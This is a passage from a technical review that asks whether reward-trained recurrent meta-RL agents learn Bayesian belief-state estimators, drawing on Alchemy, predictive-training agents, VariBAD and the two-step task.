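None of the tests so far altered a trained network's activity to see whether its behaviour changed. This matters because a network can encode a belief that has no effect on its actions. In the clearest demonstration, *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict sequences, and then trained them further to choose rewarded answers. The task's hidden state had two parts, only one of which affected the reward. For each network, they measured how well they could decode its belief about the other part. They also replaced the input history with one that had the same evidence about the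 part that affected the reward but different evidence about the other, and measured how much the network's decision changed.

After further training on examples of correct answers, the transformers' belief about the unrewarded part remained 98% as decodable as before, at least for the component that helped predict the next symbol, but the decision's response to that belief fell to 15% of its original level. Training on reward alone could also make decisions stop depending on the evidence while the belief stayed decodable. When the training also penalized departures from the original model, decisions continued to depend on the belief. Decoding would have given nearly the same result in all these cases.

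The recurrent networks in this study need to carry whatever their later updates depend on, even if the current decision doesn't use it. For example, the carer with a new baby may decide whether to feed it based only on the probability that it is hungry, but still needs a belief about whether the baby is placid or ravenous to update that probability.

The most direct intervention is to change the decoded belief and check whether the output changes as it should. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) does this with a transformer trained to predict a process with three hidden states, where the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated exactly. Some linear readouts recovered the belief almost perfectly but failed when used to change it. These readouts were fitted without a penalty on large weights and tended to pick out features that did not control the prediction as expected.

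Results from language models also vary in how much editing internal activity changes behavior. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), inserting activity associated with a strong belief about a user's preferences shifted a model's recommendations, while inserting a random vector barely did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents in a grid world that sometimes acted poorly even though their activity contained the relevant information. Editing the text of their reasoning strongly changed which actions they preferred, but editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive they were had much less effect.

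These models all learned to predict sequences before any training on reward, so they are not a direct test of RL². In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on recurrent policies trained in the RL² style, in mazes and simple video games. Once a policy had adapted to a task, its activity followed nearly the same loop in every episode. When the researchers disturbed either the activity or the state of the environment, the activity soon returned to the loop.

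This shows that the loop is stable, but the researchers did not compare the activity with an exact belief. The activity could have returned to the loop because new evidence corrected a disturbed belief, or because the network had simply learned a stable routine.

### Which of P, O and R the studies tested

Alver and Precup's claim needs evidence about both the belief and the functions used to update it. Several studies trained networks only to predict or to earn reward, then compared them with an exact solution. These studies differ in which functions the correct update depends on and in how closely they tested those functions.

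| Study | What the correct update depends on | Evidence about P, O and R |
|---|---|---|
| Alver and Precup | R, since the tasks in each pair differ only in which arm or end pays | The agents' choices fit R |
| Lambrechts and colleagues | P and O | The activity carries information about the belief, but there is no separate test of either function |
| Hennig and colleagues | P and O, with the reward as one of the observations | Changing the omission probability in P changes how long the activity lasts after an odour |
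| Mikulik and colleagues | For the bandits, only counts of wins and losses, or similar statistics of the rewards | The choices reflect R and the prior over payout rates |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | P and O, with feedback after each action | The activity encodes θ, a parameter of O |

Hennig and colleagues came closest to testing P, and Schwarcz and colleagues came closest to testing O. Neither study recovered a whole function from a network. R has been tested least directly as part of an estimator. In the bandits, a network can count wins and losses without the payout rates, which matter only when it uses the counts to choose an arm.

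The engineer's procedure for a sealed estimator would be a more complete test. A researcher would set a reward-trained network's belief to several known values, give it the same action and observation each time, and calculate P and O from the updated beliefs. None of these studies tried this. It requires a reliable way to set the network's belief, and the failures in *Pretty Linear Liars* show that an accurate readout of the belief may not provide one.

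## Where reward-trained estimators fail, and what prediction training adds

An agent that relies on a learned state estimator should fail wherever that estimator can't be right. Alver and Precup used this idea to explain several previously reported failures of recurrent meta-RL agents. They ran no new experiments on these failures, and two more ordinary explanations are always possible: the agent may have explored too little during training, or training may not have found good weights.

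### Sparse rewards

Alver and Precup reported in 2020 that RL² performs poorly when rewards are sparse, that is, when most steps give no reward. Their explanation is that the estimator can't update its belief about the task identity without an immediate reward.

An agent learns nothing about the task from a missing reward only if every candidate task would have given no reward at that step. The reward factor in the belief update is then the same for every task and cancels. In the grid with a hidden goal, this happens only when the agent visits a cell that is not the goal in any candidate task. Any other cell without a reward rules out the task that has its goal there.

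Trained agents can use this evidence. In that grid, Zintgraf and colleagues' VariBAD agent predicted no reward in the cells it had visited and a high reward in the rest. They also tested agents that had to find a goal on a semicircle of radius 1 and received a reward only within 0.2 of it. RL² adapted quickly there too, but was less stable than VariBAD over 30 episodes, ten times as many as in training.

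Poor exploration during training explains the sparse-reward failures at least as well as a lack of evidence does. An untrained network moves more or less at random. If it seldom reaches the goal, nearly all its runs earn the same return, so the outer loop gets almost no information about which weights are better. The network then never learns an estimator, even though the evidence it would need is available. Comparing the network with an exact Bayesian agent would help separate the explanations, because a real lack of evidence would hurt that agent too.

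### Tasks outside the training family

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals on its right, then tested it with goals on its left. The RL² policy mastered new goals on the right almost at once. When the goal was on the left, the robot still walked right, but more slowly, which they took as a sign that the policy had detected the unexpected rewards.

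Alver and Precup argue that the estimator can't compute a correct belief about a task it never encountered in training. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a task with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the evidence. But the policy could just as plausibly have caused the failure. Training never rewarded the network for walking left, so even if the estimator had correctly inferred that the goal was on the left, the policy layer would not have learned to act on that belief.

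The same experiment suggests that methods without a state estimator can have this problem too. Houthooft and colleagues also tested MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which adapts by changing its weights instead of updating a belief. After one weight update, it also walked the wrong way, at about its usual speed. After ten updates it did better than RL², though each update used 8,192 steps of experience. A direct test would train the recurrent agent with the goal's location as an input and then give it a location on the left. If it still walked right, the policy would be at fault.

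Alver and Precup explain the results on Meta-World in the same way. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) introduced this benchmark, which has 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing an object. Alver and Precup write that RL² performs poorly even in the simplest mode because it did not train on the test tasks.

The simplest mode, ML1, uses only one kind of task. The agent trains on 50 random arrangements of the object and the goal and is tested on 50 others, which are new only in the sense that a bandit with new payout rates is new. If this kind of novelty were enough to make RL² fail, it should also have failed on the 300 new bandits on which its inventors tested it. Zintgraf and colleagues report that VariBAD fully solved two of the three ML1 tasks, so the new arrangements are no great obstacle in themselves.

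The explanation fits the harder modes, ML10 and ML45, better. In these, the agent trains on 10 or 45 kinds of task and is then tested on five kinds it has never seen. *METTA* describes these held-out kinds as outside the training distribution, and current methods perform worse on them than on ML1.

Even in those modes, part of RL²'s poor record comes from the scale of the rewards. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that researchers had been comparing results from two different sets of reward functions under the same benchmark name. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for success was about 1,200 per step under the old functions and 10 under the new ones. RL² takes its last reward as an input, and it received these large values unscaled. On ML10 and ML45, it did about as well as MAML with the new rewards but much worse with the old ones, where it matched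 the low scores in the original report. The test tasks were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. McLean and colleagues think the unscaled inputs made the network hard to optimise.

RL² can be hard to train even when it doesn't have to infer the task. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it failed to find a working policy in most environments, even when it was trained and tested on a single fixed version of each. An ordinary algorithm with a similar recurrent network had the same trouble. Since the task never varied, the failure must have come from training itself rather than from misidentifying the task.

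### Alchemy

Alver and Precup's best case is the Alchemy benchmark (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), a game in which an agent dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does, and it changes every ten trials to another of 167,424 possibilities. Some rules hold in every chemistry. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects.

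Wang, King and colleagues compared trained agents with an ideal observer, which keeps an exact belief over the chemistries and searches for the best actions within each trial. They also compared the agents with a simple program that uses potions at random until a stone reaches its highest value.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 284 |
| Transformer-based agent (V-MPO) | 156 |
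| Random potions | 146 |
| LSTM-based agent (IMPALA) | 140 |

Alver and Precup write that the benchmark's complexity prevents the agent from forming an accurate estimator. The evidence supports their view that the failure lies in the estimator. By the ideal observer's calculation, V-MPO's actions gave it enough information to identify, or nearly identify, the chemistry. But it used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, so it apparently wasn't using that information. When Wang, King and colleagues gave the agent the ideal observer's belief as an extra input, in a symbolic version of the game without 3D graphics, its score rose sharply and it began to use fewer potions in later trials. The agent could therefore gather evidence and act on a belief, but it did not turn the evidence into a belief.

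Task complexity is a weaker explanation for this failure than training on reward alone. In another experiment, the agent had to report during training how many stones of each appearance and how many potions of each colour were present. In the symbolic game, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's, with no extra input at test time. The chemistries were as complex as before, so training on reward alone had held the agent back. Training it to report the hidden chemistry helped less, even though the counts were already visible. The agent may have needed a usable description of what it saw more than a rule for updating beliefs.

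*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also improved significantly on the earlier symbolic results, with an algorithm that plans during play. This result is further evidence that the game is not too complex to learn, but the method changes how the agent chooses actions, so the result doesn't isolate the estimator's effect.

### Why prediction is a stricter teacher

Kuo and colleagues tested whether training an agent's estimator on prediction gives the agent better beliefs. Their agent has a recurrent encoder with 256 units, followed by a narrow bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units. The bottleneck outputs the mean and variance of a short latent vector. Two small decoder networks predict the next observation and reward from a sample of that vector and the agent's next action. Their prediction errors train the encoder. A separate policy network reads the bottleneck and learns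 from reward, but its training signal never reaches the encoder. For comparison, Kuo and colleagues trained an RL² agent with the same layer sizes and no decoders, so that reward trained the whole network.

The correct prediction depends on the belief and on all three of the task's functions:

Pr(o′, r′ | b, a) = Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) P(s′|s,a) O(o′|s′,a) Pr(r′|s,a,s′)

This quantity is also the denominator in the belief update. An agent that predicts perfectly for every action must therefore represent P, O and R in some form, although it need not keep them separate. The observation decoder in this design maps the latent vector and the action directly to the next observation, so it merges P and O.

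An agent trained on reward only has to learn what changes its best action. In the standard Tiger problem, it can earn the maximum expected reward whether it assumes its hearing is 85% or 90% accurate. But the two assumptions lead to different predictions. After one growl on the left, the probability that the next growl also comes from the left is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 if its hearing is 85% accurate, and 0.82 if it is 90% accurate. Training a network to predict what it hears therefore pushes it towards the right accuracy, because the wrong one makes its predictions worse.

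Prediction training can also make an estimator learn details that the belief state doesn't need. Suppose the tiger is sometimes silent, with the same probability behind either door. A predictor has to learn that probability, although it cancels from every belief update. In image-based tasks, such details can make up most of what there is to predict. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, studied agents that learn a model by reconstructing the image they have just received. Such a model can do this by copying the image, which leaves its transition function undertrained. When they hid random patches of the images during training, the model could copy less and had to rely more on its own prediction from the previous step. Planning with the model then worked better in three of four simulated control tasks and about the same in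 the fourth.

### Six kinds of task with exact beliefs

Kuo and colleagues chose tasks for which they could compute both the exact belief and the best policy:

- **Two-armed bandit:** The payout rates are unknown and fixed, and the agent gets 40 pulls.
- **Changing bandit:** Each arm switches at random between two payout rates over 300 pulls. There are three versions.
- **Stationary Tiger:** The agent's hearing is 80% or 70% accurate.
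- **Moving Tiger:** The accuracies are the same, but the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
- **Oracle bandit:** One of eleven arms reveals which of the others pays most.
- **Hidden-goal cart:** The agent controls a cart's speed on a track with a goal at +1 or −1. The reward is a noisy measure of the distance to the goal.

They then applied state machine simulation to the bottleneck layers. The table gives the average squared error of the mapping in each direction, multiplied by 100. The two directions use different units, so the useful comparison is between the two agents within each direction.

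| Task | Activity to belief: RL² | Activity to belief: predictive | Belief to activity: RL² | Belief to activity: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Stationary Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Hidden-goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |
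| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

Both agents came close to the best possible return in every row except the oracle bandit. Their scores alone would not have shown that their activity differed.

The Tiger results support part of Alver and Precup's thesis. A mapping network could recover the exact belief from the reward-trained agent's activity at least as accurately as from the predictive agent's. The large errors came from mapping the exact belief to the reward-trained agent's activity. The reward-trained network keeps details of the history that the exact belief discards, as Mikulik and colleagues had found with bandits. Prediction training, as Kuo and colleagues set it up, removed much of this extra detail.

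In the two-armed bandit and the cart, the reward-trained bottleneck also carried less of the belief. For the bandit, the mapping network recovered the counts of wins and pulls much better from the recurrent layer just before the bottleneck, where the error was 1.19. The bottleneck evidently did not pass all of this information on to the policy. The agent still played almost perfectly, so it can't have needed what was lost, as one would expect if reward preserves only the distinctions that matter for action.

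The predictive agent also agreed with the exact belief only in the part of the network designed to represent it. In the bandit task, its recurrent layer was further from the exact belief than RL²'s in the reverse direction, with an error of 21.4 against 11.4.

The two agents' returns also differed in the hardest Tiger task, where the tiger moves and the agent's hearing is only 70% accurate. Only the predictive agent came close to the best possible return there.

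### The oracle bandit

In the oracle bandit, one of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the best arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the best. The agent has six pulls. The oracle gives only 0.55 on average, but an agent that pulls it first can then collect 5 on each of the other five pulls, for a total of about 25.6 before discounting. An agent that ignored the oracle and tried the ten arms one by one would average a total of 14.4.

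The predictive agent learned the best policy. The reward-trained agent learned to pull the oracle first, giving up reward to do so, but did not use the answer consistently. At least by the end of training, its difficulty was in using a number such as 0.3 to choose the right arm among ten and keeping that choice for the remaining pulls, rather than in exploration.

The exact belief was fairly easy to recover from the reward-trained agent's recurrent layer, with an error of 0.51, but much harder from its bottleneck, with an error of 6.45. The information had entered the network but did not reliably reach the part that chose the action. The recurrent layer may simply have been storing the oracle's reward, so its lower error doesn't show that it had computed a belief.

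This case resembles Alchemy, where the reward-trained agent also gathered the evidence it needed but failed to use it. Here there are ten possible tasks instead of 167,424, and one pull is enough to identify the task, so an estimator trained on reward can evidently fail even when the problem is much simpler.

### How much of the improvement comes from prediction

In addition to the prediction loss, the encoder's training penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution over the latent vector and the previous one at each step. Recording a distinction therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the penalty. This encourages the network to merge histories that lead to the same belief, which neither reward nor prediction does by itself.

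When Kuo and colleagues removed the penalty from prediction training, results in the harder tasks became much worse, and on two measures they were worse than with reward alone (RL²). In the oracle bandit, the output dissimilarity from belief to activity rose from 0.03 to 0.59, compared with 0.12 for RL². In the moving Tiger task with 70% accuracy, the output dissimilarity from activity to belief rose from 0.02 to 0.28, compared with 0.03 for RL², although the runs varied widely.

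In a second variation, Kuo and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward signal, which brought no consistent improvement. They attribute the better representations largely to predictive learning. That is fair as a comparison with reward, but the first variation suggests that in the harder tasks, much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

The variation without the penalty also shows that a low error in one column of the table is not enough. In the oracle bandit, its error from belief to activity was only 2.64, close to the full design's 2.33, but its output dissimilarity was very large. The belief-to-activity column measures errors in units of the network's own activity, and small errors there can still change which arm the agent pulls.

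### Better beliefs and new tasks

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether the predictive agent performed better when the task changed. They trained both agents on the moving Tiger task with 70% accuracy, then tested them with 80% accuracy, without further training. The predictive agent's average return was about −15.9, close to the optimum, and the reward-trained agent's was −25.6.

This doesn't show that the predictive agent inferred the new accuracy. It had trained with only one value of O, and an exact estimator for that value would still move from 0.50 to 0.70 after one growl, when the correct belief was now 0.80. Underestimating listening accuracy reduces reward fairly little, as in the standard Tiger problem. The reward-trained agent had also done worse on the original task, so some of its disadvantage on the new task may have carried over.

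In the other test, the agents first trained on oracle bandits in which the best arm was always one of the first five, then continued training on versions in which it was one of the next five. The predictive agent learned the new versions significantly faster. Because the weights were still changing during this second stage, the result concerns how useful the learned representation was for further training, not how well the agent could adapt through its activity alone.

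### VariBAD

VariBAD is an earlier agent built on the same principle. Its recurrent encoder also outputs a mean and a variance, its policy takes both as input, and prediction errors train the encoder. Zintgraf and colleagues note that removing the decoder and its training objective turns VariBAD into RL². They also usually avoided training the encoder on the reward signal, after finding that doing so sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm.

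The main difference is what the encoder has to predict. At each step of training, VariBAD uses its current belief to predict every transition and reward in the run, including those still to come. It can do this because its latent vector describes the task, which stays the same throughout. In the grid, the vector's variance fell almost to zero when the agent found the goal, and its mean settled on a fixed value. This design would not suit a moving tiger, because a single unchanging vector can't describe a changing state. The agent that Kuo and colleagues built predicts only one step ahead, so its latent vector can change.

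In both agents, learning to predict shapes what the encoder tracks, but the agents do not use the predictions to choose actions. The policy maps the belief directly to an action, and VariBAD does not use its decoder after training.

### Belief geometry in sequence predictors

Networks can acquire belief states from prediction training alone. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a hidden Markov model. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and each new symbol moves the belief to another point. For one of their processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear map from the transformer's activity reproduced it.

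The transformers also distinguished some beliefs that imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities further ahead. A network that learned only the next-symbol probabilities would have merged these beliefs. Training scores a prediction at every position in the sequence, so information that doesn't affect the next prediction may be needed a few symbols later.

These predictors had no actions to choose, so the result is cleaner than Kuo and colleagues', but the setup is less similar to RL². The result also relies on decoding, and the editing failures in *Pretty Linear Liars* occurred in a transformer trained on a similar process.

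### Giving uncertainty its own place

Some recent designs build the belief into the recurrent state. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) starts from RWKV, a recurrent architecture that trains in parallel like a transformer but carries a fixed-size state. The paper proposes dividing what the policy reads into two parts, one for the agent's estimate and one for its uncertainty.

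Xiao tried a simplified version on a task where the agent must guess whether a hidden label is −1 or +1 from noisy readings. The noise level varies between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.05 for waiting for another reading. The version with separate uncertainty earned 0.919 on average, and an ordinary recurrent summary earned 0.924. When the test episodes were noisier than any in training, the version with separate uncertainty scored higher, 0.650 against 0.643. Each version had only three training runs, and both differences are within the reported error.

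Setting aside the second part of the state for uncertainty does not ensure that it measures uncertainty. In Xiao's basic version, reward is again the only training signal, so the policy can use that part for anything that helps it choose when to guess. Xiao also tried training the state to match the exact belief about the label, which was available in the simulation. This lowered the return in the noisier episodes to 0.634, possibly because the agent had become too specialised in the noise levels it trained on.

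## Why a belief-tracking policy looks model-based in the two-step task

Alver and Precup expect model-based behaviour from an RL² agent because they think an accurate belief requires a model of P, O and R. Their example is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a network on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. The task is small enough that we can calculate what an exact state estimator would believe on every trial and which of the three functions it would need.

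### The two-step task and the stay-probability test

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. On each trial, a participant starts in S1 and chooses between two actions, a1 and a2. Action a1 leads to S2 on 70% of trials and to S3 on the other 30%, and a2 does the reverse. In either of these second-stage states, the participant chooses again, between two options that each pay money with some probability. The four payout probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, but the transition probabilities never change.

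Trials with a rare transition are the most useful for distinguishing model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a participant chooses a1, lands in S3 and is rewarded. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose a1 again because reward followed that choice. A model-based learner raises its estimate of S3's value and, since a2 usually leads to S3, becomes more likely to switch to a2.

The stay probability is the proportion of trials on which an agent repeats its previous first-stage choice. Researchers calculate it separately for each combination of transition (common or rare) and outcome (reward or no reward). Under model-free control, a reward raises the stay probability whatever the transition. Under model-based control, a reward raises it after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one.

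People combine model-free and model-based control in the two-step task. Daw and colleagues tested 17 participants for about 200 trials each and found that rewards made them more likely to repeat a choice overall, but that the effect also depended on whether the transition was common or rare. When they fitted a mixture of the two kinds of control to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

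Planning brings almost no benefit in this version of the task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free and a model-based agent, each with its best settings, and the agents got a reward on 55.8% and 55.7% of trials respectively. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found no relation between planning and reward at any of the learning rates and levels of randomness they simulated. Researchers who wanted planning to increase reward therefore had to change the task, mostly by making the outcomes less random, which also made it easier to do well without planning.

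### The network's model-based profile

Wang and colleagues used a modified version of this kind. Action a1 led to S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25, and a2 did the reverse. The second stage involved no choice. One of the two states gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other gave it with probability 0.1. The better state was picked at random for each run of ten trials and stayed fixed during the run, so its identity was the task identity that the network had to infer.

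The first-stage action that usually leads to the good second-stage state has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the other has 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. An agent that always knew the good state would therefore average 0.70 per trial, against 0.50 for one that chose at random. The paper gives the expected values of the two actions as 0.9 and 0.1, but those are the values of the second-stage states.

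Wang and colleagues trained the network, a 48-unit LSTM, with the same model-free algorithm they used in their bandit experiments. They describe its stay probabilities as having a "perfectly model-based profile". Unlike the human participants, the network showed no sign of a model-free component. When they withheld the last reward from its inputs, its performance fell to chance.

That control shows that the network used its rewards, but not how it used them. A planner and a habit learner would also fall to chance, because reward is the only input that depends on which state is good. Wang and colleagues cited Akam and colleagues for other possible interpretations of the stay probabilities.

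### The same choices from a belief and a fixed rule

Let b be the probability that S2 is the good state. After the agent takes action a, reaches state s and receives reward r, the belief update is

b′ ∝ P(s|a) Pr(r | s, S2 is good) b

with a matching expression for the possibility that S3 is good. The transition probability is the same in both expressions, since a1 leads to S2 75% of the time whichever state is good. It therefore cancels, leaving only the reward factor.

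This factor is easiest to follow in odds, b/(1 − b). A reward at S2 is nine times as likely if S2 is good (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by 9. No reward at S2 divides them by 9. At S3, a reward divides the odds by 9 and no reward multiplies them by 9.

Under a fixed rule, the agent chooses a1 if b is above 0.5, a2 if it is below, and either with equal probability if it is exactly 0.5. The table shows what this agent does after choosing a1 with a belief of 0.5.

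| What happens after a1 | Model-free prediction | Model-based prediction | New b | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 (common), reward | Stay | Stay | 0.9 | Stay |
| S2 (common), no reward | Switch | Switch | 0.1 | Switch |
| S3 (rare), reward | Stay | Switch | 0.1 | Switch |
| S3 (rare), no reward | Switch | Stay | 0.9 | Stay |

The rule matches the model-based prediction in every row, although the agent never works out where an action would lead. In this latent-state strategy, the agent infers a hidden state from past outcomes, and a fixed rule turns that inference into an action.

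A longer history weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. After three outcomes in favour of S2 the odds are 729 to 1, and one outcome against it lowers them to 81 to 1, so the agent stays with a1. Over a run of ten trials, an agent with an exact belief always repeats its choice after the two outcomes that support it, but only about half the time after the two that count against it.

The agent also loses nothing by not planning. At either second-stage state, the outcome correctly indicates which state is good with probability 0.9, so both actions are equally informative and exploring has no value. The rule earns about 0.67 per trial over the ten trials, the most any agent can earn without being told which state is good.

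A planner with the same belief would make the same choices. It would calculate an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.4b for a1 and 0.7 − 0.4b for a2, and prefer a1 whenever b was above 0.5. In this version of the task, choices alone therefore can't show whether an agent with an exact belief plans ahead.

### Where knowledge of the transitions sits

The rule pairs S2 with a1 because a1 usually leads there. It therefore encodes some knowledge of P, but this knowledge is used to choose an action from the belief, not to update the belief. It is also much less than the full transition function, since the same rule is best whether a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. Reward training can find the rule by favouring whichever action has produced more reward on average after similar histories.

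Suppose the experimenters trained the agent and then swapped the transitions, so that a1 usually led to S3. The agent's belief about which state was good would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. But by following the same rule, the agent would reach the wrong state most of the time. Once it had identified the good state, its average reward per trial would be 0.30 instead of 0.70.

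Alver and Precup are right that an agent that tracks its belief should look model-based in this experiment, but their explanation doesn't hold here. They attribute the behaviour to an estimator that has to model P, O and R. In this task, the estimator needs only R. O contributes nothing to the inference because the agent sees exactly which second-stage state it has reached, and P cancels out. Their explanation leaves out the policy, which makes the agent's choices respond to the transitions.

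The network could still have learned more about P than the rule requires. Its value layer had to predict future reward during training, and the expected reward of a1 at a given belief depends on the exact transition probability. When b is 0.9, for example, the expected reward is 0.66 if the transition probability is 0.75 and 0.53 if it is 0.55. The stay probabilities would be the same whether or not the network had learned the exact transition probability.

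### When the transitions also reverse

Akam and colleagues suggest a change to the task that would make the inference depend on P. Suppose the transition probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the two actions occasionally swap their usual destinations without notice. The agent must then infer both which state is good and which action usually leads to it.

Let m be the probability that a1 currently leads to S2 most of the time. Reaching S2 after a1 has probability 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the transition factor no longer cancels. Reaching S2 after a1 multiplies the odds m/(1 − m) by 4, and reaching S3 divides them by 4. If m starts at 0.50, one trial in which a1 leads to S2 raises it to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94. If the chance of a reversal is 2% per trial, the estimator must also allow for one, which lowers m from 0.80 to 0.79 before the next choice.

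In this version, Alver and Precup's requirement covers the transitions. An estimator that used 0.6 and 0.4 as the probabilities would multiply the odds by only 1.5 each time, so it would be slow to detect a reversal.

A fixed rule can still choose the action by selecting a1 if b and m are both above 0.5 or both below it, and a2 otherwise. But no weighted sum of the two beliefs gives the right answer in all four cases. Akam and colleagues likewise write that a latent-state strategy would need hidden states that combine the two kinds of evidence non-linearly. In Wang and colleagues' network, the policy layer takes only a weighted sum of the LSTM's activity, so the LSTM would have to compute the combination. It needs a quantity proportional to (2m − 1)(2b − 1), which a planner also gets when it compares the two actions' expected rewards, so applying the learned rule differs little from planning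 one step ahead.

The stay-probability test can also make a belief-tracking agent look model-free here. Suppose an agent with an exact estimator starts with b and m both at 0.50, so its beliefs favor neither state as the good one and neither action as the one that leads to it. It chooses a1, reaches S3 and gets a reward. Its beliefs now favor S3 being good and a1 leading there, so it chooses a1 again. Without the reward, they would have favored S2 being good and a2 leading there, so it would have switched. The agent stays after a reward and switches after none, whichever state it reached, which is the model-free pattern.

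This agent uses P and R exactly as Bayes' rule requires, yet its choices look habitual. Akam and colleagues found a similar effect in a model-based agent that learned the transition probabilities as it went. When its estimates depended mostly on the latest transition, its choices depended more on the reward alone than on the combination of reward and transition.

### Agents that pass the test without planning

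Akam and colleagues wanted to know how reliable the usual tests are when planning is worthwhile. They simplified the task so that common transitions had a probability of 0.8 and each second-stage state had a single action. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The changes gave planning a clear advantage, with the best model-based agent getting a reward on 64.9% of trials and the best model-free agent on 59.4%.

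The model-free agent now showed part of the model-based pattern. Its stay probability depended on the combination of transition and reward, even though its learning rule ignored transitions. This happened because of the action values the agent had stored before the trial. When one action has a much higher stored value than the other, the agent is more likely to choose correctly and also more likely to repeat its choice whatever happens. After a correct choice, 80% of trials end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, compared with 20% after a wrong choice. The agent therefore tends to have had a strong preference already on those two kinds of trial.

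Researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether the agent's choice was correct. This removed the spurious effect for the model-free agent and left about two-thirds of the effect for the model-based one. The artefact is unlikely to explain the network's profile, because a model-free agent of this kind still repeats choices more often after a reward than after no reward.

The correction doesn't help with two other agents that Akam and colleagues built. The *reward-as-cue* agent treats the second-stage state it last reached, and whether it got a reward there, as a cue for its next choice. It learns by model-free methods which action earns the most reward after each of the four combinations. It ends up choosing a1 after a reward in S2 or no reward in S3, and a2 otherwise. These choices match the four responses in the table above, but the agent keeps no belief from one trial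 to the next.

A rule that uses only the last state and the last reward earns a reward on about 60% of trials, more than the ordinary model-free agents do. An RL² network could follow this rule with almost no memory. In the ten-trial version that Wang and colleagues used, the rule would average about 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.67 for an exact estimator. So a network could earn nearly the maximum reward and pass the stay-probability test without accumulating any evidence.

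The *latent-state* agent accumulates evidence by using Bayes' rule to update the probability that each second-stage state is the good one. It allows for a small chance that the good and bad states have swapped since the last trial, and usually chooses the action that leads to the state more likely to be good. With the best settings, its reward rate did not differ significantly from the model-based agent's.

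The reward-as-cue agent is easy to identify from a longer stretch of behaviour, because only the last trial affects its next choice. The latent-state agent is much harder to tell from a planner, because for both, the influence of an outcome fades over several trials and depends on the transition in the same way.

### Why the trial-by-trial predictions differ

The model-based agent that Akam and colleagues simulated keeps a separate value for each second-stage state. After each trial, it moves the value of the state it visited partway towards the reward it received and leaves the other unchanged. It then plans by weighting the two values by the transition probabilities.

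The latent-state agent assumes that one of S2 and S3 is good and the other is bad. A reward at S2 is therefore evidence that S3 is bad, so the agent updates its expectations for both states at once, even if it hasn't visited S3 for some time.

The table compares the two agents after three visits to S2, of which only the first two were rewarded. Both agents start with no preference. The learning rate (0.5) and the probability of a swap (about 3%) are the values Akam and colleagues used in their comparison.

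| After | Model-based: value of S2 | Model-based: value of S3 | Latent-state: expected reward at S2 | Latent-state: expected reward at S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A reward at S2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Another reward at S2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| No reward at S2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The model-based agent now values S3 slightly more than S2, mainly because its estimate for S3 hasn't changed from its initial value. With the randomness used in the simulations, it would choose a1 45% of the time in this situation. The latent-state agent still treats S2 as probably good and would choose a1 81% of the time.

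Differences like this make it possible to tell the agents apart by model fitting. Akam and colleagues simulated ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, then fitted every type of agent to every set of choices. Each set was most probable under the type of agent that produced it. The differences between the latent-state and model-based fits were small but highly significant. Akam and colleagues warn that identifying the strategy would be harder with real subjects, who complete far fewer trials and may mix strategies.

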